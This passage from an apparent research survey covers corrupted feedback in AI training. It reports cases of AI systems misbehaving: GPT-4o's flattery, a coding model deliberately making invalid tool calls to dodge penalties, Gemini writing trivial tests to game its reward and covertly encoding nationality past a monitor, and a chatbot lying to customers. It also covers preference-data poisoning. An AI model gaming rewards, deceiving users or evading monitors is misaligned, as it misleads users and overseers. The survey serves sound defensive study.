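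If the chatbot planned at all, it did so on a small scale, since training rewarded it over only one or two turns of conversation. Attempts to extend this to ten turns were too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. Nothing in the experiment resembles AIgov's campaign of false feedback. In the 2018 report's terms, the results are evidence of indirect incentives, but they do not show whether language models act on direct ones.

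### GPT-4o in April 2025

Within six months, a similar problem reached the public. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and included newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the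 shift, because users sometimes prefer agreement.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also been trained on, so the trial was unlikely to reveal flaws in those ratings. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

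By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

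The corruption here was mainly in the feedback, since users could read every word they rated. When the model deepened someone's anger or doubts, it may also have changed the person. OpenAI reports no sign of planning. The update combined several changes, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment, so the episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal alone.

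### A live test with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of such a signal in an experiment at Meta, using the hearts that people can give the company's chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a reward predictor to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this predictor had. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

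| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The helpfulness score came from a second predictor, which the team had trained on comparisons by expert raters.

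Users tend to leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes did so in every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Ending conversations early is unlikely to make them more pleasant, so the training seems to have reinforced a surface feature of the messages that got hearts rather than what led users to leave them.

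Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users went on to give hearts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide which models to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Those checks are essential because even an accurate prediction of what users will reward is little evidence of whether the reply helped them.

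### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

The cases of GPT-4o and Meta's heart reactions show that users' reactions can make a deployed chatbot behave worse. The broader claim that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training has become harder to defend in 2026. The older evidence was already mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models before RLHF, but that a later check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this.

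In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A *base* model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows. Two of the models also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the average results for the three models.

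| Sycophantic behaviour | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase came earlier, during instruction tuning, when models learned to protect the user's self-image.

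These findings weaken the usual explanation, but they do not establish what happened in GPT-4o. The preference training in these models used preferred and rejected answers, without a reward predictor that kept learning from users. Instruction tuning may also pass on the effects of earlier ratings. OpenAI, for instance, uses example answers written by existing models, which may already have learned to please.

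People's own preferences favour agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three large collections of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In one collection, from paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. If ties are left out and the answers differed in no other way, the Bradley-Terry formula converts these figures to a reward difference of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. For a collection from annotators in five countries, the difference is only 0.10.

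Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. The collections differ most when the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while the annotators from five countries chose it 2.3 points less often than the less agreeable one. The corruption therefore depends on who gives the ratings and what instructions they receive, so developers have some control over it.

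Agreement can also increase without any human rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often when the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they de-emphasized those values. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points with no further training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot had used similar information to identify the users it could exploit.

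Sycophancy may also change the people who give later ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who talked to agreeable chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their views. Participants also trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. If these people later evaluate the same chatbot, they may sincerely rate it higher, and their ratings will not show that the chatbot influenced them.

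## 2023 to 2026: careless, mistaken and malicious ratings

Raters can also give wrong feedback without any influence from the system they rate. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose a fair account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the muddled account that replaced it as specific and accurate.

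When Wu pressed thirteen AI judges to abandon a judgement, the median judge did so 91% of the time. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of comparisons, that nobody found until months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### How reversed answers distort rewards

Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is 3 for a clean kitchen plus 0.5 for every minute saved. Raters compare clips that differ only in cleanliness or only in time taken, and careless clicks reverse 20% of their answers.

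| Difference between the clips | True difference in reward | Votes for the better clip | Votes after 20% reversals | Fitted difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean kitchen | 3 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| One minute saved | 0.5 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 0.30 |

The better clip still has the higher fitted reward in both rows, but the larger difference has shrunk more than the smaller one. This matters when the robot has to trade one against the other. If it skips the kitchen to save five minutes, it loses 3 and gains 2.5 in true reward. In fitted reward it loses 1.22 and gains 1.48, so it skips the kitchen.

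Someone who chooses which answers to reverse needs fewer reversals than someone who picks them at random, especially when raters are closely divided. If 62 of 100 raters prefer the quicker clip, 13 reversals give the slower one a majority. If 95 of 100 prefer the clean kitchen, it takes 46 reversals to give the dirty one a majority. Wu found a similar pattern in reward predictors for language. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the predictors' ability to tell good answers from bad ones, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it largely intact.

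### What standard tests miss

Wu also swapped labels at random. With 10% swapped, a predictor with 86 million parameters lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons, which few developers would notice. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for a predictor with two billion parameters.

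A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful, since halving every reward leaves their order unchanged. Wu therefore used the predictors to choose the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the choices with a predictor trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the choices improved on a random pick. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information, and the choices were no better than random. Yet the corrupted predictor, which had come to give longer answers higher scores, kept scoring its own choice higher as the number of answers grew.

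Other experiments found milder effects. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a predictor trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With half the labels arbitrary, it still scored 0.757, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels and still found the same trend as with clean labels. But that noise was drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula itself, in which people quite often pick the worse answer when two answers are close. Such errors increase the number of comparisons needed, but they do not bias the fit as careless clicks do.

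### Correcting for a known error rate

If a designer knows the share of reversed answers, $\varepsilon$, they can undo the effect on average. In the kitchen example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and 77.2% of the recorded votes favour the clean kitchen, so the original share in favour was (0.772 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 95.3%.

Language-model developers can apply the same idea in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on comparisons, without a separate reward predictor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected training penalty. If $L$ is the usual penalty for the recorded choice and $L'$ the penalty for the opposite choice, it is

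$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L-\varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This equals the penalty on the true choices when averaged over the reversals. The correction assumes that every comparison has the same chance of reversal. It is undefined when that chance is 50%, because the denominator is zero.

A related correction works for yes-or-no judgements. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An AI judge looked at the final screenshot and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Let $e_-$ be the share of failures that the judge approves, and $e_+$ the share of successes that it rejects. If $\tilde r$ is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the corrected reward is

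$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

If the judge approves 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for an approval and about −0.14 for a rejection. Successes then receive an average reward of 1 and failures 0, as intended. This guarantee requires constant error rates and a judge that does better than chance. The designers also have to estimate the error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan did this by setting aside a third of the tasks they had written and labelling the outcomes.

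They trained a separate agent for each of three operating systems. The average success rate on three benchmarks was 23% before this training, 31% after training on the judge's raw verdicts and 36% after training on corrected verdicts.

It is unclear why the correction helped. If the error rates are constant, it only shifts and rescales the reward, so the same policy is best with or without it, apart from the effect of discounting later rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan note that the scale of rewards can affect how stably such agents train, which may explain the gain. The correction for comparisons is different, because reversals there shrink large and small rewards unequally.

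They also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens. If one kind of failure always looked like success in the final screenshot, an agent that learned to produce it would earn a reward of 1.29 every time, more than the average of 1 for an agent that completed every task.

### R3M: an error term for each comparison

Designers often don't know the error rate. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead try to find the wrong answers while fitting the predictor. Their method, R3M, gives every comparison $i$ its own error term $\delta_i$. If the person chose clip A over clip B, the modified Bradley-Terry formula is

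$$P_i(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B+\delta_i)}}.$$

A large error term lets the predictor accept that somebody chose A without raising A's reward. Free use of these terms would explain away all the data, so R3M minimises the usual penalty plus a charge for their size, $-\ln P_i+\lambda|\delta_i|$. For a given predictor, the best error term is

$$\delta_i=\max\left\{\ln\left(\frac1\lambda-1\right)-(R_A-R_B),\;0\right\}.$$

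With $\lambda=0.2$, the logarithm is 1.39. If the predictor puts the chosen clip ahead by 2, the error term is zero and training proceeds as usual. If it puts the chosen clip behind by 3, the error term is 4.39, which raises the predicted probability of the choice from 5% to 80% and cuts the choice's influence on the rewards from 0.95 to 0.2. An answer that contradicts the predictor therefore has only a weak influence on the rewards, whether the rater or the predictor is wrong.

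The theory assumes that only $s$ of the $n$ comparisons are corrupt and that the true error terms stay below some limit. If the predictor has to learn the rewards of $m$ combinations of state and action, its squared error is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\frac{s+m}{n}$$

for some constant $c$. The error vanishes as data accumulates if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$, but not if a fixed share of the answers is wrong. The theorem also says little about R3M itself. It sets the charge so high that an error term always costs more than it gains in fit, so every fitted term is zero and the bound applies equally to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

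The case for R3M therefore rests on its experiments, which use a lower penalty. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on comparisons with artificial errors. The table shows results at the highest level of each kind of error, as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieved. Each cell lists ordinary training first, then R3M.

| Error in the comparisons | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
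|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, mostly on close calls | 0.79 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
| Too much weight on the end of the clip | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| The clearest 25% of pairs reversed | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

Across all levels, R3M did better in 26 of 27 settings, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In the last row, both methods largely failed. This seems to contradict Wu's finding that errors on clear pairs do little damage. The results probably differ because Wu measured how well a predictor ranked ordinary answers, whereas a robot in training seeks out the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so errors about the best and worst clips matter most.

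Bukharin and colleagues also added error terms to DPO and used this version to train a language model on human comparisons, without introducing artificial errors into the data. An AI judge preferred the trained model's dialogue answers to those of the starting model 64% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. The method assigned error terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons.

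### Training on the most plausible comparisons

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows for a stronger adversary, which inspects the whole dataset and can change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in any way, including the descriptions of the clips. "Offline" means that the agent learns from this dataset alone.

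Their method first fits the predictor to the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons that it can explain best, by repeatedly dropping the least probable answers and refitting to the rest. When the data covers some kinds of behaviour poorly, the method also collects all the reward functions that explain the answers nearly as well as the fitted one, then looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. Such a policy avoids behaviour whose high reward depends on a few doubtful comparisons.

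The guarantee limits how far the policy falls short of the best one, and the limit depends on what the dataset covers. If the comparisons vary enough in every feature that affects the reward, the shortfall grows almost in proportion to the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker conditions, which concern only the features that matter for a good policy, it grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For 1% corruption, $\varepsilon$, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, and each is multiplied by factors that grow with the length of the task and the number of features. Collecting more data does not remove the shortfall, since the adversary can still change 1% of the larger dataset.

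These results assume that rewards and the effects of actions are linear functions of known features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a large gridworld and left tests on language models to future work.

### Raters who improve with practice

Some raters get better as they learn what they like. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) models this with a *duelling bandit*, a learner that repeatedly offers a person two options and receives only their choice between them. At round $t$, the person may misjudge the difference in value between the options by up to a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and a lower $\rho$ makes this limit shrink faster. An adversary can choose the errors within the limit, even after seeing the options.

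The learner's algorithm, RoSMID, adjusts its choices in small steps towards what people prefer. It takes smaller steps when $\rho$ is high, so that early mistakes do not lead it too far astray. Cheng and colleagues prove that its total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than

$$d\,\max\{\sqrt T,\;T^{\rho}\},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the options vary. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth, even if it knows $\rho$. Over 10,000 rounds, the maximum is 100 for any $\rho$ up to 0.5, but 1,000 for $\rho=0.75$. So errors that fade quickly cost almost nothing extra, while slowly fading ones dominate. Surprisingly, this rate is the same as in earlier results for related problems where errors need not fade at all.

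In simulations with 100,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the theory predicts. The proof requires that value falls steadily with distance from a single best option and that the learner knows $\rho$. If $\rho$ is unknown, the designer has to choose between learning quickly from good feedback and protecting against bad feedback. The assumption that errors fade would not fit raters whom the model learns to mislead.

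### Small amounts of poisoned data

Malicious raters can do harm with a small share of the data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models with 3% or 5% of their preference data poisoned. Nearly all were vulnerable to some degree, and larger models were not consistently safer. Most models behaved almost normally outside the conditions the attack targeted, so ordinary tests could easily miss the change. As the poisoned share rose from 0.01% to 5%, the effect grew roughly exponentially. The DPO correction for random reversals barely helped, reducing the average effect of one attack from 30.0 to 28.6 points.

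The number of poisoned comparisons may matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that when developers fine-tune a model on example answers, the absolute number of poisoned examples mainly determines whether an attack succeeds. If this also holds for comparisons, adding clean ones would do little to prevent an attack.

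*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that removes or weakens the comparisons that would affect training most if somebody reversed them, without trying to identify which labels are false. For a simple class of policies, Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on how far any set of at most $K$ reversals can move the trained policy from the one that clean data would produce. The designer has to supply $K$. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards useful data.

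Their main tests reversed 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. When the reversals affected the most influential comparisons, removing those comparisons lowered divergence from the clean policy to 0.018, from 0.155. Against a more targeted attack, divergence was only 9% lower with the best version of the defence than with a simpler safeguard. With fewer than 20% of labels reversed, the defence could do more harm than the attack. This leaves a gap in protection at the much smaller shares that Fu and colleagues used to change models' behaviour, although the two teams studied different attacks.

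### Errors where the policy scores highest

All these methods assume that errors are rare, limited in size or made at a known rate. Training can break each of these assumptions, because the policy moves towards whatever the predictor overrates, even if the agent did not cause the original error.

Suppose the cleaning robot sometimes pushes dust into a corner of the living room and parks in front of it. Raters watching through the room's camera see a clean floor, and they prefer this to sweeping the dust into the bin, which takes longer. At first, the trick appears in 10 of 1,000 comparisons. Raters get those 10 wrong and the rest right, so the error rate is 1%.

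R3M has no basis for flagging these ten answers, because no other comparison contradicts them and the predictor can fit them by giving the trick a high reward. Removing the least plausible 1% of comparisons would remove ten honest ones instead. Correcting for a 1% error rate would hardly change the rewards, because the correction assumes that errors are spread evenly, whereas every answer about the trick is wrong.

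The bound for R3M can still hold, because it weights each error by how often the behaviour appears in the data. If the predictor overrates the trick by 3 compared with honest sweeping, the squared error is 9, but this adds only about 0.09 to the average over the dataset. Once the robot always uses the trick, the average squared error over its behaviour is 9.

Mandal and colleagues' cautious policy would probably avoid the trick. If the designer allows for 1% corruption, all ten answers could be false, so the trick is worthless under at least one plausible reward function. But this protection lasts only while the corrupt share stays below the designer's limit. In interactive reward learning, an agent without such caution adopts the trick, so more and more of the new comparisons show it.

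Suppose people compare the trick with honest sweeping another 660 times. In 600 cases the robot is parked in front of the dust, and the raters prefer the trick. In the other 60 it is in the kitchen (30 cases) or the hall (30 cases), so the raters can see the dust and prefer sweeping. A predictor fitted to all 660 answers rates the trick higher by ln(600/60), or about 2.3. The 60 correct answers look like rare errors. R3M would reduce their influence, and a method that discards the least plausible 10% of answers would remove them all.

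All 600 wrong answers come from one vantage state, which the totals don't show. In a vote between the three vantage states, those answers count as one reading against two. If at most one of the three is corrupt, sweeping must be better.

R3M could use this information if it had one error term for each vantage state instead of one for each comparison. A single penalty would then cover all 600 wrong answers. The method would still need comparisons of the same behaviour from several vantage states, because either a blocked view or a better way of cleaning could explain the 600 answers. Even these comparisons would not help if the robot hid the dust under a rug, because raters would make the same mistake from every vantage state.

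## 2022 to 2026: separating feedback from action in language-model training

Methods such as R3M repair ratings after people give them. Developers can also change how they collect ratings to give the model less chance to influence them. Decoupled approval does this by asking for feedback on a query action drawn independently of the action the model takes. No large developer appears to have announced training language models this way, but the usual ways of collecting feedback already separate it from the model's actions to different degrees.

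### Stored answers, live ratings and automatic scores

| Source of feedback | Who judges what | When | What the model could influence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | A paid rater judges a reply in somebody else's conversation | After the system has saved the conversation | The earlier turns and the wording of the reply |
| Live ratings | A user reacts to a reply in their own conversation | During the conversation or soon after | The same, plus the user's mood, beliefs and expectations |
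| Automatic scores | A program or AI judge scores an agent's work | After the agent has acted | The files, tests or screen that the judge examines |

Meta relied mainly on paid raters for feedback on the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how some raters chatted with the characters and judged every turn, while others read saved conversations and judged the last reply or ranked alternative replies. The alternatives could come from different models, so a rater might judge a reply that the user never received. Such a reply is close to a query action that differs from the action taken.

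The separation protects against anything the chatbot did to the user earlier. If ten friendly turns lead a user to add 2 to every mark, a rater who reads the conversation later won't necessarily do the same. But the rater still has to read a reply to judge it. Suppose a candid reply is worth 1 and a flattering one 0, and flattery adds 2 to the mark any reader gives it. The flattering reply then gets a 2 and the candid one a 1, whichever the model sent to the user. This makes flattery a self-aggrandizing action, so drawing a second action can't cancel its effect.

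Meta also had its raters rank replies by how engaging they were. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased users' engagement in week-long trials, but using separate raters does not make engagement a better measure of what is good for the user. Nie and colleagues found signals from live users too noisy to serve as the main reward. They used predictions of only two of these signals, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, to select training examples.

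Live users give feedback on responses they have already received, and they reward only some of what a developer wants. In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues found that their predictor sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a heart. They relied on a separate safety reward to counter this bias. The predictor was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

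Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains on live reactions much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' responses to its coding model Composer, turns them into rewards, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

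Composer also learned to avoid penalties. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid requests on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, so it was never penalized for failing them. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

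Decoupled feedback would have removed the gain from the invalid requests, because each one would have deleted the feedback on whatever query action the model had drawn, good or bad. But somebody would have had to judge an edit that the user never received, and Cursor's users respond only to what Composer did.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users, and that every attempt amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for the clarifying questions, because monitoring caught the drop in edits. It is less convincing when users enjoy the cheating, as many apparently enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery.

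Automatic scores can be the easiest to corrupt, because an agent may be able to change the evidence before it is scored. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites findings that coding agents exploit or modify tests when this earns reward, and that training can also teach models to exploit AI judges. Cursor encountered this problem while training Composer 2.5, which it trained partly on programs from which an agent had deleted a feature. The model had to restore the feature, and the program's tests determined the reward. Cursor reports that creating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

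*DeepInnovator* (2026) instead separates the model that suggests improvements to a research agent's work from the model that decides whether the revised version is better, so the agent can't raise its score just by echoing the suggestions. But the agent could still learn to produce work that scores well without being better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the scores kept rising while the quality fell.

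### MONA rewards forecasts

Automatic scores cause a further problem when an agent works in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the final score back to all the earlier actions, including any that made the score misleading. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent this. Each action earns an immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$, which estimates how much the action will help later. In state $s$, training favours the action $a$ with the highest

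$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

MONA doesn't give an action credit for rewards that later actions earn. Suppose the cleaning robot can cover the living-room camera with tape and then push the dust under the sofa. Ordinary training gives the taping credit for the high mark that follows. Under MONA, the taping earns only what the overseer expects it to contribute, so an overseer who sees no use for tape on a camera will give it nothing. The overseer doesn't have to work out what the robot would have done next.

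The DeepMind team tested this by having the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge checked that each test was correct but not that the tests covered the whole problem. In one case, the program had to remove adjacent duplicates from a list. After ordinary training, the model wrote test after test for an empty list, then a program that always returned an empty list. It received a high reward but did badly on a better set of tests that it had not seen. With MONA, it received less reward but did better on the unseen tests.

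Both methods used the same rewards at each step, and both ran ten times. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This makes it hard to know how often an ordinary coding model would behave this way.

In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the researchers' synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, making a Welsh applicant's finances sound healthy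 and the same figures sound worrying for an English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no sharp drop and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The reward is 1 for each box and −0.01 for every other step, so the agent gets more reward by blocking the camera and delivering a second box, even if this takes dozens of extra steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results for a neural-network agent, using data the DeepMind team released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% with MONA.

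### What MONA gives up

The overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought the move was a mistake would have given it low approval, so MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the models of 2025, both because of this limitation and because they thought those models posed limited risks.

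MONA can still do better than the overseer. Suppose $r^A$ is the total reward that an expert with policy $\pi$ would go on to earn after the agent's action, so that training favours the action with the highest

$$r^I(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[v_\pi(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $v_\pi(s')$ is the expert's expected total from there. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so the agent's choice is at least as good by this measure. The *MONA* paper proves that an agent that chooses this way in every state earns at least as much as the expert overall. If the expert is already perfect, so is the agent. These results concern the reward in the formula, which may itself be wrong.

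Ignoring later rewards also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid a long hack, because it can start one by accident. The paper gives an example with two paths. One brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. If the 100 came from tampering, only the more short-sighted agent would reach it, and it would do so without having planned to.

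MONA keeps two parts of decoupled approval: judgements that take long-term consequences into account, and training on the current step alone. These parts accounted for most of the fall in tampering in the REALab experiments. MONA drops the independent query action, so the overseer judges the action the agent takes. Instead, it requires approval not to depend on the action's actual outcome.

A single action can therefore still corrupt its own approval, as when driving under the shelf presses the praise button. A language model can likewise hard-code the expected answers to its tests in one step, or flatter a user in one reply. The DeepMind team expects people to detect such hacks more easily than hacks spread over many steps, and recommends making each step small enough to judge accurately.

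### When the forecast depends on the outcome

In the loan task, hidden information about nationality came back when approval depended on what an action led to. A frozen copy of a model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. The model in training was no longer setting up its own later action, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model's decision.

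Delegating the forecast to a better predictor carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without saying that the reward would be undeserved. The overseer would then approve the summary. The researchers prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. Under a stricter rule, the overseer would approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out plans that they could recognise as good and yet could not carry out.

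Heath tried replacing the grid's perfect approval signal with a learned one. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, a second estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It does show that simple models and a short training run are not enough to replace perfect approval.

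### Judging after simulated consequences

A model can also mislead a person into making a wrong forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A chatbot advises a customer, the customer decides what to buy, and a second model simulates the consequences. The rater judges the advice only after seeing these consequences.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable television at the lowest suitable price is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The chatbot falsely says that one of them has 8K, and the customer, now 90% sure, buys it. An immediate rating reflects an expected value of

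$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8,$$

while honest advice to buy nothing gets 0. After the customer learns the truth, the lie is worth −1 and honesty wins.

The simulation can discourage lying without being perfect. If the second model isn't shown the conversation and estimates a 30% chance that the television has 8K, the lie's average reward is −0.4, still below 0, and the chatbot can't raise it by lying more persuasively. But if the second model wrongly estimates a 70% chance, the average reward is 0.4, and training will reinforce the lie. Liang and colleagues stress that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation when its words can't affect it. However, the chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates.

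The experiments used small chatbots trained on 10,000 comparisons per task, with a larger language model playing both the customer and the rater. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction, but the value of their decisions fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the value of decisions.

The team then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which determined the regret rate.

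| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the facts | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when a customer can check a claim after buying. It provides less evidence about errors in the simulation, since participants learned the true facts and the shop's products were simple. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

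### Feedback before or after the consequences?

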